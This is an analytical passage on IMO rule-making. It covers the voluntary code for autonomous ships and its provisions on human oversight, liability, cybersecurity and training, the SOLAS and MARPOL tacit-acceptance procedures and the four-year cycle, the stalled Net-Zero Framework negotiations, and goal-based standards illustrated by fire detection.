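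Operators must "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the task, but someone who has watched a screen for hours may not be ready, and a developing collision may not leave the "ample time" that operators are supposed to have under the code. Constant readiness also reduces the labour that autonomy saves. At MSC 111, some states wanted effective human oversight in every mode of operation, while another view was that the code should not create unintended barriers to new technology. The text is closer to the first position because it rules out a ship for which no human is responsible.

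Friedman also asks whether the systems aboard and ashore could together run the ship with no human involved. The code defines a remote operator as a qualified person, which suggests they could not. But it also allows software to be an "agent" that supervises a function. The most natural reading is that software may supervise individual functions as long as a human master can intervene in all of them, but the code could state this more clearly.

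### Innocent passage and pollution

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea, as long as they do not threaten its peace, good order or security. Friedman argues that an autonomous ship could accidentally lose this right if its sensors gathered sensitive information about the coast or its systems interfered with local communications. She notes that the code mainly covers risks to the ship's systems, with little on the dangers those systems pose.

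She is largely right about the code's security chapter, which concentrates on protecting the ship. But the legal risk is probably smaller than she suggests. The relevant items in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea concern acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering with communications, which would not normally include accidents. A coastal state could still object under the convention's more general test, which concerns the state's security. A ship that continuously records its surroundings and sends the data to another country may attract more suspicion than a conventional ship, even though conventional ships also carry radar and cameras.

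The drafters left these questions open. The preamble requires the code and the use of autonomous ships to conform to the law of the sea. The resolution urges governments to facilitate the ships' safe operation, but only if they are satisfied that a ship complies with the code and with any additional measures needed in their waters. This leaves wary coastal states a good deal of discretion, and shipowners cannot be sure that a certificate will get their ships into every port.

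Friedman's objection about pollution is weaker. The convention defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea, so she asks whether a spill caused by software would count. But the definition includes indirect introduction, and people own the ship, send it to sea and command it. Friedman accepts that keeping a human in charge might help solve the problem. She also mentions a newer treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, in force since January 2026. Its rules on environmental impact assessment may require more monitoring than the code does.

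### Who pays after an accident

The code identifies a responsible master but does not specify who pays for damage. Suppose the container ship hits a fishing boat after its software misreads the situation and the remote master reacts too late. The shipowner, the company running the centre and the software developer might all have contributed. Under the code, software should be traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it, and logs should be available to the flag state and accident investigators. These provisions would help establish what happened, but they don't determine how the loss is divided or give the fishing boat's owner a right to see the logs.

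That difficulty of proof is a reason for the strict liability that one state raised at MSC 111. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The main argument for leaving it out, which the Legal Committee's earlier review supports, is that other treaties already deal with it. For example, shipowners are strictly liable for oil spills from tankers whether a person or a computer made the mistake. Collision claims are harder because they usually depend on fault, and courts have little experience of judging fault when software was navigating. Morgan expects that insurers will have to revise risk models built around human behaviour.

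### Cybersecurity

An attacker who controls a remote operations centre may control every ship connected to it. In IMO's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22* (2025), Canada, Indonesia and Japan proposed a new draft of the security chapter and asked the committee to check that the rest of the code also covered cybersecurity adequately. The adopted text covers cybersecurity in several chapters. Operators must be able to detect intrusions, the ship must verify who sent the data it receives, and an incident in one communication system should not compromise all the others.

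Most of these provisions are brief and depend on other documents for detail, including cyber-resilience requirements from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS (2026) notes that it also contributed definitions and technical input to the code, and its members may issue certificates under the code. These members have expertise that many governments lack, but they both help write the standards and check compliance with them.

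References to other documents can also become outdated quickly. One footnote in the code cites the third revision of the IMO's guidelines on cyber risk, without allowing for later versions, and MSC 111 approved the fourth revision at the same session. The IMO will address cyber risk more broadly in a separate Maritime Cyber Code, which will also be voluntary. DNV reports that MSC 111 approved a road map for the new code and that a working group will meet in 2027.

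### Training and jobs

*IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (Marine Link, 2023) reported that the IMO had accepted that STCW, its seafarer training treaty, was relevant to autonomous ships. Under the adopted code, remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those in the treaty, plus training in remote operations. But the wording that MSC 111 kept for jobs in the remote operations centre makes the treaty's standards optional. A government could rely on that wording to certify operators with little or no experience at sea.

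The stricter standard would protect safety and give jobs ashore to experienced seafarers. Over time, however, too few candidates might meet it, since fewer crewed ships would mean fewer places to gain experience at sea. The code partly allows for this by letting flag states count remote work as sea service when officers renew their certificates, but that doesn't help people trying to qualify for the first time.

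In IMO's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission, federations of shipmasters and transport workers joined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in proposing a new text for the chapter on people. The adopted chapter covers fatigue, rest and clear lines of authority, but the code has no provision for seafarers who lose their jobs. The Cook Islands raised that problem at MSC 111, and the committee's report records no answer.

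Others expect the change to be slow enough for the industry to adapt. Morgan thinks crewed ships will dominate for the foreseeable future and large-scale displacement is not imminent. In IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a professional institute for marine engineers, Captain Panos Stavrakakis predicts that "momentum will be slow" because shipping is conservative about investing in new technology. Both forecasts come from people in the industry. Even if they are right about the world fleet, countries that supply many seafarers could be affected much earlier than others.

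## How does tacit acceptance work, and how much time does it save?

Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted seven sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS. None entered into force, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, part of a legal database on maritime treaties. The 1960 convention relied on explicit acceptance. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority in the MSC and another in the IMO Assembly, then formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, including two thirds of the governments represented on the MSC. Twelve months later, it would bind every party except those that had declared they did not accept it.

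The requirement became harder to meet as more states joined, because those that took no action on pending amendments still counted toward the total. Two thirds is ten governments when there are 15 parties, 40 when there are 60, and 60 when there are 90. The convention had needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, including seven from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping. IMO notes that amending an early convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

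Most of the governments that failed to accept probably had no objection. Ratification began when messages travelled slowly, as a way for governments to check that their representatives abroad had not exceeded their instructions. IMO explains that many states still prefer to sign first and ratify later because this gives them time to pass the necessary laws. Parliaments rarely treat a technical change to ship safety rules as urgent, and under the 1960 rules, not getting as far as accepting a change had the same effect as refusing it.

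In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included the stranded amendments. It entered into force in May 1980, so the changes agreed in 1966 took about fourteen years to bind anyone. The new convention also had a different procedure for amending its technical rules, called tacit acceptance, which governments had already included in the 1972 convention on collision rules and in MARPOL.

### Article VIII, step by step

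The procedure is in Article VIII of SOLAS, which i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as amended* reproduces in full. For most of the technical annex it works like this:

1. A party proposes an amendment. The IMO's Secretary-General circulates it to all parties and IMO members at least six months before the MSC considers it.
2. The expanded MSC adopts it by two thirds of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
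3. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to every party. It counts as accepted after two years, unless the committee sets a different period by a two-thirds vote when it adopts the amendment. That period cannot be shorter than one year.
4. The amendment fails if, within the period, more than a third of the parties object. It also fails if the objecting parties together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
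5. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after the acceptance date, for every party that has not objected.

Suppose SOLAS had 150 parties. At least 50 would have to attend a meeting to adopt an amendment, and if only 50 came, 34 votes would be enough, though in practice many more attend. To block the amendment afterwards, 51 governments would have to object in writing. Under the 1960 rules, the same number could block an amendment simply by not replying. The main change is that governments that don't reply are now counted as accepting the amendment.

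The 1960 amendment rules had nothing like the tonnage test, which could let a fairly small group of the largest registries block a rule that most governments support.

Article VIII removed two other sources of delay. The Assembly, which meets every two years, no longer votes on amendments. A state that joins SOLAS after an amendment has been accepted joins the convention as amended, so new members no longer delay earlier amendments.

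Governments can also amend SOLAS at a special conference if one party asks for one and a third of the parties agree. The conference adopts amendments by a two-thirds majority, and the same acceptance rules normally apply. A conference in December 2002 adopted the ship security code this way, and the code took effect in July 2004.

### Opting out

A government that dislikes an amendment can object to it, and the amendment then doesn't bind that government until it withdraws the objection. The government can also exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment enters into force, or longer if the committee allowed for that when it adopted the amendment.

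If a state objects to an amendment, other parties no longer have to recognize its ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers, so its ships could have trouble in foreign ports. They must still recognize the certificates of a state that has only taken the temporary exemption. When France approved the convention, it entered a reservation against the rule on objecting states, calling it contrary to international law.

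Objections and delays are both rare in the record. The i-law list covers more than 50 sets of SOLAS amendments adopted from 1981 to 2018 and gives the date each entered into force. Its notes mention one objection and two one-year delays. The United Kingdom objected in December 1993 to an amendment adopted in April 1992, but the amendment still took effect in October 1994. Egypt applied one set of amendments from October 1995 instead of October 1994, and Panama had until January 1997 to apply a regulation that bound others from January 1996.

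The list has no amendment that objections blocked, but it records changes that became part of the treaty, so a blocked amendment would probably not be on it. Even so, the contrast with the 1960 convention is very large, since none of that convention's seven sets of amendments succeeded.

The adoption vote probably accounts for much of this. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the committee to be adopted, so opponents numerous enough to block it later could often have defeated it there. Objections could stop an adopted amendment mainly if many governments stayed away from the vote or changed their minds, or if the minority included the largest fleets.

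### What it cannot change

Tacit acceptance does not apply to the articles of SOLAS or to chapter I of its annex, which has the general rules on surveys, certificates and port inspections. Two thirds of the parties must formally accept a change to either, and the change then binds only those that have accepted it. A government that accepts later is bound six months after accepting, so parties may be under different versions of the treaty for a while.

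Tacit acceptance does not cover new conventions. SOLAS 1974 could enter into force only twelve months after 25 states with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage had accepted it. New treaties still face this kind of wait, which lasted thirteen years for the Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004.

New chapters in the technical annex qualify for tacit acceptance. Governments have added several this way, including chapters XIII and XIV, which they adopted in 2014 and which took effect in January 2016 and January 2017, respectively. The planned chapter on autonomous ships can therefore use tacit acceptance too, as long as it does not change chapter I. That seems manageable, since the voluntary code already has its own certificate.

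The exclusion of articles from tacit acceptance may matter more for the people who operate these ships. The words "serving on board" are in an article of the seafarer training treaty. If the same exclusion applies there as in SOLAS, changing the words to cover remote operators would need explicit acceptance. That is a good reason to prefer an interpretation or a separate standard.

### Working back from 2032

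The deadline for adopting the binding code follows from Article VIII. For the code to enter into force on 1 January 2032, the amendment would have to count as accepted six months earlier, on 1 July 2031. The IMO's deadline for adoption is 1 July 2030, a year before that, so the plan already assumes the shortest acceptance period the treaty allows. With the default period of two years, the committee would have to adopt the code by July 2029.

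The radio amendments of May 2026 are on almost the same schedule. They are due to take effect on 1 January 2028, according to Singapore's maritime authority, MPA (2026), and the legal minimum accounts for 18 of the 19 months in between.

There is less time for drafting than the 2030 deadline implies, because the MSC must approve and adopt the code at separate sessions at least six months apart. Since 2022 it has met twice in even-numbered years and once, around the middle of the year, in odd-numbered ones. If it keeps to this pattern, its last session before the deadline will be in spring 2030, and it will have to approve the draft in mid-2029. Drafting is due to start in 2028, so the working group would have about 18 months, compared with the 49 months the voluntary code took.

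The drafters will begin with a complete text, and the committee could arrange extra meetings. But if adoption slipped to a session in late 2030, only about thirteen months would remain before January 2032, which is less than Article VIII requires. Under the committee's scheduling policy, the code would then normally enter into force in January 2036.

### The four-year cycle

That policy is the four-year cycle, which the MSC first agreed in 1991 and later stopped following. A 2014 circular, MSC.1/Circ.1481, restored it and set 1 January 2020 and 1 January 2024 as the first two common dates. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates takes effect on the next one, so the deadline to adopt amendments for the 2020 date was 1 July 2018.

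The four-year cycle exists because tacit acceptance had made SOLAS so easy to change. According to i-law's list, new SOLAS requirements took effect on sixteen different dates from 2006 to 2015, or about one every seven and a half months. Each date could mean new equipment or changed drawings for shipyards and owners, and new regulations for governments to write. A shipyard signing a contract needs to know which rules will apply when it lays the keel. With a common date every four years, it can plan for one set of changes at a time. IMO's 2014 drafting guidance lists "harmonized and periodic timing of entry into force" among its three main principles.

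IMO's circular allows amendments outside the cycle only in exceptional circumstances, and gives two examples:

- A serious accident or near miss shows a danger to a significant part of the world fleet. Similar incidents must be likely if nothing is done, and the existing rules must be inadequate or missing.
- Another body, such as a different international organization, changes its rules in a way that SOLAS cannot accommodate by other means within the cycle.

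Codes that already have their own timetable, such as the one on dangerous goods, are exempt. The 1991 version was looser because it allowed a shorter period to correct a mistake or for "any other compelling reason". Neither of the current examples covers a technology that develops faster than expected. But they are only examples, and the circular is guidance that governments "take into account", so the committee can still choose another date.

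The committee's next session, MSC 112 in December 2026, is likely to show both how much delay the cycle can cause and how far the committee is prepared to depart from it. MSC 111 approved draft amendments that would give coastal states free access to certain ship-tracking data. DNV reports that, if MSC 112 adopts them, they may enter into force on 1 January 2032. If the committee had been able to adopt them in May, with the radio amendments, they could have taken effect in January 2028. Adopting them seven months later would therefore delay their effect by four years. The same delay applies to a minor change about portable ladders in the cargo holds of bulk carriers.

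MSC 112 is also due to adopt amendments on gas carriers and gas-fuelled ships, yet DNV expects these to take effect on 1 July 2028, barely more than the minimum 18 months after adoption. Many of the changes for gas carriers turn interpretations that governments have already agreed into binding text, so the industry probably needs less time to prepare. The rules for gas-fuelled ships also affect ships that owners are ordering now.

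### How long amendments have waited

The IMO says that amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, which was accurate before the cycle returned. The UK Government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) gives exact dates for four sets adopted between May 2011 and June 2013, all of which took effect 18 or 19 months after adoption.

The wait has varied much more since then. One of the longest was for a very small change, a footnote that the committee added in 2019 to the forms on which ships record their equipment. The footnote took effect in January 2024, according to another Singapore circular, MPA (2022). The committee had missed the cut-off for the 2020 date by about a year. Exceptions to the cycle include a set of amendments that took effect in July 2024 and those of January 2026, according to the UK Government's *Amendments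 to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026).

| Adopted | In force | Full months between |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | January 2013 | 19 |
| May 2012 | January 2014 | 19 |
| November 2012 | July 2014 | 19 |
| June 2013 | January 2015 | 18 |
| May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 |
| November 2016 | January 2020 | 37 |
| June 2017 | January 2020 | 30 |
| May 2018 | January 2020 | 19 |
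| June 2019 | January 2024 | 54 |
| November 2020 | January 2024 | 37 |
| May 2021 | January 2024 | 31 |
| November 2022 | July 2024 | 19 |
| June 2023 | January 2026 | 30 |
| June 2025 | January 2028 | 30 |
| May 2026 | January 2028 | 19 |

The median wait for the eleven sets of amendments since 2016 is 30 months. These sets are only a selection, so the true median could be somewhat different. But the pattern is consistent with the rules, under which an amendment adopted just before the cut-off waits 18 months and one adopted just after it waits almost 66. If the committee adopted amendments evenly through the cycle and made no exceptions, the average wait would be 42 months.

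The committee can partly make up for the delay by inviting governments to apply amendments early. IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation II-1/12* (2020) invited them to apply one change about three years before it became binding. The committee did the same for new rules on life-saving equipment, in IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to the SOLAS Convention* (2021), and for safer arrangements for pilots boarding ships, in IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025). Early application helps willing governments, but it brings back some of the differences between countries that a common date is supposed to prevent.

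Rules about a ship's structure take even longer to reach the whole fleet because, unless an amendment provides otherwise, Article VIII applies them only to ships whose construction begins on or after the date the rules enter into force. The draft amendments for gas carriers use a more detailed test based on the dates of the contract, the keel and the delivery. Under that test, a ship contracted in June 2028 and delivered in June 2032 could still follow the old rules. The binding code for autonomous ships need not follow this model for everything, because much of an autonomous ship's behaviour depends on software, which owners can update on existing ships.

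### The time saved

No one can know how long a modern amendment would take under explicit acceptance, but the SOLAS conventions of 1960 and 1974 give a rough idea. The first took 59 months from adoption to entry into force, and the second took almost 67. Both were major treaties that shipping states had good reason to join, so routine amendments would probably take longer, and those of 1966 to 1973 never entered into force. Tacit acceptance takes 18 or 19 months at its quickest, so it saves at least three to four years.

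If governments adopted the autonomous ship code in July 2030, it would take effect in January 2032 under tacit acceptance, but in roughly January 2036 if they had to accept it explicitly and did so as slowly as they accepted SOLAS 1974. Missing the cut-off could delay the code by the same four years, because an amendment that just misses a date in the cycle waits about as long as SOLAS 1974 waited for its ratifications. The amendment would still have a known date and bind nearly everyone on the same day, which owners and shipyards may value more than speed.

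Tacit acceptance does not shorten the negotiation, and may lengthen it. Because silence counts as consent, a government that dislikes a text has a strong reason to fight it in the committee, before the vote. It can also try to delay the vote, as opponents of the Net-Zero Framework, the IMO's planned climate rules, succeeded in doing in October 2025.

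## What happens to tacit acceptance when states disagree?

The Net-Zero Framework, the IMO's plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, would add a chapter to Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution. Annex VI has 111 parties with about 97% of the world fleet by tonnage, according to Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework*. MARPOL, like SOLAS, normally uses tacit acceptance for such changes. But the procedure starts only once states have adopted a text, and in December 2026, twenty months after approving the draft, they still had not adopted it.

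### What the framework would do

The framework combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions. The standard limits the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy a ship uses, including those from producing the fuel. Port Technology's *IMO approves global shipping net-zero regulations* gives the baseline as the 2008 level of 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. Ships over 5,000 gross tonnes would face two limits. The looser limit would be 4% below the baseline in 2028 and 30% below it in 2035, and the stricter limit would be 17% below in 2028 and 43% below in 2035. In 2028, a ship would meet both limits at or below about 77 grams and miss both above about 90.

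Ships over a limit would have to buy "remedial units". The draft proposed charging ships that exceeded the looser limit $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The payments would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries, and cleaner ships could sell credits to dirtier ones.

### From approval to adjournment

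At MEPC 83 in April 2025, Saudi Arabia asked for a roll-call vote on the draft. 63 states voted in favour, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. Abstentions did not count towards the total, so 40 votes would have been enough, as IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Third Session* (2025) explains. Saudi Arabia and 15 other states opposed the decision and reserved their position on adoption. Ten island states, led by Tuvalu, complained that the draft was too weak. The United States did not attend the meeting, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association.

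Adoption is harder than approval because it requires the votes of two thirds of the annex's parties present and voting. In April 80% of the votes had been in favour, so supporters had reason to expect success at the extraordinary session that October. By October, however, the United States was campaigning against the framework. GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed* reports that the United States had rejected the draft in August as a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organisation".

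On 17 October, the last day of the session, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn it for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), by CIMAC, the engine industry's international council, reports that several states changed position. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had supported the framework in April but abstained, while China and India voted for the delay.

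A vote to adjourn was not necessarily a vote against the framework. China had openly supported adoption before the meeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, and many states that voted for the delay had not declared a position. But supporters probably lacked the two-thirds majority needed for adoption. If only the 49 states that opposed the delay had voted for adoption, 25 votes against would have been enough to defeat it.

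Winning the vote might not have been enough either. The Maritime Executive notes that states with more than half of the world's tonnage could still have blocked the measure by objecting in writing. Liberia, which has one of the largest registries, was among the opponents. The tonnage test may therefore have affected the outcome even though no state used it.

### The fight over the procedure

Opponents also challenged the acceptance procedure. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces Article 16 of MARPOL, which governs amendments. Tacit acceptance is the default for amendments to annexes, but the committee may require explicit acceptance instead when it adopts an amendment. The article doesn't specify what majority that decision needs.

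The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed using this option, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Many states supported them, while others insisted on the usual procedure. The drafting group left both options in its text, as LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), from the company that runs Liberia's registry, records. With 111 parties, the two options would have worked as follows:

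| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A party that does not reply | Counts as accepting | Counts as not accepting |
| What decides the outcome | 37 objections block it, as do objections from parties with half of world tonnage | It needs 74 acceptances from parties with at least half of world tonnage |
| Entry into force | At least 16 months after adoption, on a date set in advance | Six months after enough parties accept, with no set date |
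| Who is bound | Every party that has not opted out | Only parties that have accepted |

The 16 months include at least ten for objections and six more before the amendment takes effect. If adopted in October 2025, the amendment would have entered into force on 1 March 2027 (Williams, 2025, *IMO Meeting Report*). The drafters had based the later dates in the text on that assumption. The first monitoring year was to start on 1 January 2028, ships were to submit their data for checking from January 2029, and the limits were to tighten until 2035.

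Explicit acceptance would have put all these dates in doubt. For the framework to take effect by 1 January 2028, 74 governments with enough tonnage would have had to accept it by 1 July 2027, less than 21 months after adoption. If the framework had taken as long to enter into force as SOLAS 1974 did, it would have started in about May 2031, after the dates for the 2028, 2029 and 2030 limits had passed. BIMCO thought it unclear whether requirements with expired dates would apply at all, and could not rule out that some would apply retroactively. States could have changed the dates only by reopening a text they had already approved.

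Article 16 already lets any party notify the IMO, before an annex amendment takes effect, that it will be bound only after its express approval, so a state that wanted explicit acceptance only for itself did not need the proposed change. The proposal would also have stopped the framework from binding the states that wanted it until at least 74 parties had accepted.

The committee never voted on the procedure. BIMCO says the committee came close, but Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn came first. BIMCO also stresses that not taking a decision "does not set a precedent". That is correct, but it means opponents can make the same proposal when the committee next considers adoption.

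### The talks of 2026

The adjournment also delayed several uncontroversial changes to Annex VI, including an emission control area in the north-east Atlantic, because the committee had put them in the same text as the framework. MEPC 84 adopted them separately in spring 2026, and they take effect on 1 September 2027, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*. That is about the shortest wait MARPOL allows. The same committee was amending the same annex under the same article, so the procedure probably did not hold up the framework.

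States at MEPC 84 mostly repeated known positions on the framework itself, but UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group's *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net-Zero Framework* describes growing support for the agreed text and little for the alternatives. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reports that the framework came through another round of talks in September largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. BIMCO (2026) was more cautious, noting that states still disagreed on several crucial issues.

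A working group met again in late November. Most states that spoke still supported the approved design, according to UCL's account in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Japan and Singapore led informal talks and summarized them, but some states objected to formally recognizing the summary. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now also argued that Annex VI could not contain mandatory contributions.

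MEPC 85 opened on 30 November. The IMO had kept 4 December free to resume the extraordinary session and vote on adoption, but the regular meeting used that day too. States put off adoption for a second time and agreed to negotiate a new legal text, based on a three-page outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single limit would at first replace the two limits, then split later, on a date and at levels that states have yet to negotiate. Shipowners could also invest in decarbonization projects, possibly for a profit, instead of paying into the fund.

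The outline moves entry into force to 2029 and the start of compliance to 1 January 2030. Tonga called it a way of "simply delaying the major fights til the next session". Tuvalu's foreign minister said island states were prepared to take the matter elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing one at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a serious argument because governments have to enforce whatever they adopt. But waiting for unity gives determined opponents more influence than the two-thirds rule does. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) cites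 a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the efforts.

The committee next meets for a one-day session on 8 April 2027, and a regular session follows from 11 to 14 October. The extraordinary session could resume a week later. Article 16 requires the IMO to circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it, which probably explains the April date. If states approve a text in April, they will have just enough time to adopt it in October, and tacit acceptance could bring it into force by about March 2029. The new dates therefore leave no more room for explicit acceptance than the old ones did.

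### Is silence enough?

The dispute revived an old question about whether a state that says nothing has agreed. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, sets out the main criticisms of tacit acceptance and defends it. Critics think it weakens explicit consent and places a heavy burden on states with small administrations, which have to monitor every amendment and object in time. A state that misses the deadline could be bound by a rule against its interests.

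Abashidze replies that international law recognizes several ways of consenting, and cites decisions of the International Court of Justice in which silence could indicate agreement. One of these, the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, is a poor example because the court refused to hold West Germany to a rule in a treaty it had never ratified. A better answer is that states accepted Article 16 when they joined MARPOL, and so agreed in advance what their silence would mean. This is different from inferring consent from silence alone.

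The scope of that advance consent is less clear. A government that joined a treaty on oil, sewage and exhaust gases could expect new technical limits, but perhaps not an international fund. Article 16 partly addresses this by requiring explicit acceptance of a new annex and requiring any amendment to an existing annex to relate to its substance. The fuel standard fits Annex VI fairly well, because the annex already regulates exhaust gases and energy efficiency. It is more doubtful whether the charges and the fund fit. According to BIMCO, the IMO's legal division advised that MARPOL could contain them if the parties so decided, but that left the political decision to the same divided states.

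The October text also left it to later guidelines to settle how the fund would spend its money and who would decide. Under tacit acceptance, a government might have become bound to a system of payments before it knew where the money would go. Critics are right that this is weak consent. Finishing the fund's rules before adoption would address this directly, whereas explicit acceptance would only give each government more time to wait for them.

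The argument about small administrations has less support in this case. In April 2025, a donor fund paid for 59 delegates from 46 countries, many of them small or poor, to attend the talks. Several of these countries argued for stronger rules. The states that proposed explicit acceptance, the United States and Saudi Arabia, were unlikely to miss a deadline.

For routine amendments, the worry is more plausible. Only 118 of the IMO's member states had delegations with valid credentials at MEPC 83, so about a third had no vote there. The committee does check whether amendments would strain governments' capacity, and it found no significant problem with two changes to engine rules adopted at the same session. A party also has at least 22 months from the circulation of a draft to give notice that the amendment will bind it only with its express approval. That is enough time to give notice, but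 an administration with few specialists may still not recognize that it has a reason to do so.

Defenders of tacit acceptance point to its long use. BIMCO describes it as the norm for amending MARPOL and SOLAS for the past fifty years. That slightly overstates the period, since neither treaty was in force before 1980, but the record is consistent. In the International Environmental Agreements Database, *Amendments To Annex I To The International Convention* reports no blocking objection to changes that took effect in 1993, and *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978* reports none to changes in 2016. These records show that the procedure works for technical amendments, but not how many silent governments had studied the text. They also offer little guidance on a measure as costly and disputed as the framework.

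The right to object is also weaker than it seems. A party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. Another article of MARPOL bars parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own, so an objecting state's ships could still face the fuel standard in foreign ports. For a country whose ships trade worldwide, objecting might change little. This helps explain why opponents tried to stop the framework before adoption rather than planning to opt out.

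The defenders' best-supported point is that tacit acceptance gives everyone a known date. Shipowners have to decide years ahead which fuels a new ship will burn, and fuel producers need to know there will be buyers. Explicit acceptance offers no date, and according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*, the IMO itself has indicated that explicit acceptance rarely succeeds. But a date is useful only once states have adopted it, so investors could not rely on the framework's original date of March 2027.

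### Where the conflict goes

The framework's history suggests that tacit acceptance is fast when the majority for adoption is secure. When it isn't, states fight over the text, the procedure and the calendar before adoption, and tacit acceptance doesn't shorten that stage. The plan allowed six months between approval and adoption. If states adopt a text in October 2027, that stage will have taken thirty months, and the text will probably be weaker.

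Tacit acceptance may even make a reluctant government fight harder against adoption, because it cannot let others adopt a text and then simply not ratify it. But the United States had rejected the framework as a tax two months before the dispute over procedure, which suggests that it objected mainly to the price on emissions. With only one such case, it is hard to tell how much the procedure added to its opposition.

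### Could the code for autonomous ships meet the same resistance?

States could contest the binding code for autonomous ships, but a split on this scale seems less likely so far. The voluntary version imposes no charge and creates no fund, and delegations generally supported its adoption in May 2026. The costs of a similar binding code would fall mainly on owners who choose to build autonomous ships, whereas the framework would affect almost every large ship.

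The law also differs because Article VIII of SOLAS, unlike Article 16 of MARPOL, does not let the committee choose explicit acceptance for a technical chapter. Only a special conference of the parties could do that, so opponents would find it harder to use the tactic of October 2025. They might still block the one-year acceptance period that the 2032 target depends on, which could delay the code by a year.

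Some reservations about the voluntary code, such as those on coastal states' consent, seafarers' jobs and liability, could become more serious once the code is binding, because states that could accept vague wording in a recommendation may not accept it in a treaty. DNV reports that MEPC 84 agreed to start work on how its own treaties should deal with autonomous ships, so environmental rules for these ships could also go through the MARPOL procedure directly.

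Opponents of the code might only need to delay it. The framework's opponents won their first year of delay with 54% of the votes cast for and against the motion. If a similar vote in the safety committee postponed adoption of the binding code past July 2030, the code would normally not take effect until 2036.

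## Should the rules state goals or prescribe means?

States that cannot amend a treaty quickly can try to write rules that need amending less often. This is the main attraction of goal-based rules, which state a result and how to judge it but leave the means open. Prescriptive rules fix the means. In an example the IMO has long used, a prescriptive rule requires the owner of a cliff to put a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling off. The rail is easy to check, but the owner has to build it even if they would rather protect people by moving the footpath inland.

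### The five tiers

The IMO's method is in its generic guidelines for goal-based standards, MSC.1/Circ.1394, now in their second revision. They arrange rules in five tiers:

1. Goals are the broad objectives.
2. Functional requirements are what a ship or system must be able to do to meet a goal. Expected performances, the criteria for judging whether it can, belong to this tier.
3. Verification is the check that the detailed rules, or the ship itself, satisfy the first two tiers.
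4. Detailed rules are the IMO's own regulations and those of classification societies.
5. Industry standards and practices cover matters such as how to test a component.

The rules therefore still prescribe means. Most of the fourth and fifth tiers consists of dimensions, numbers and named devices, each justified by the goals above it.

Under the guidelines, the top tiers should last "irrespective of ship design and technology" and be specific enough that people don't read them differently. These aims conflict because the more precisely a requirement defines success, the more it tends to assume a particular technology.

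### A fire with nobody aboard

Fire detection shows how the tiers fit together. On a conventional ship, SOLAS and its code on fire safety systems require alarm buttons at every exit from the crew's quarters and within 20 metres of every part of the corridors there. If nobody responds to a detector's signal within two minutes, an alarm must sound through the crew's quarters and the main machinery spaces. These rules depend on someone being aboard to press the button, hear the alarm and fight the fire.

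IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships approaches the same danger from the top:

| Tier | Fire detection on an autonomous ship |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fire-safety systems and equipment are effective |
| Functional requirement | The ship has means to detect, confirm and locate a fire |
| Expected performances | Six criteria, including timely detection in every space with a fire risk, independent means of detection and confirmation, and a second alarm if nobody acknowledges the first |
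| Verification | The flag state agrees the criteria with the applicant, reviews the risk assessment and test results, and has the ship surveyed |
| Detailed rules | The relevant SOLAS fire rules and the classification society's own rules |
| Industry standards | Standards for detectors, cameras and cables |

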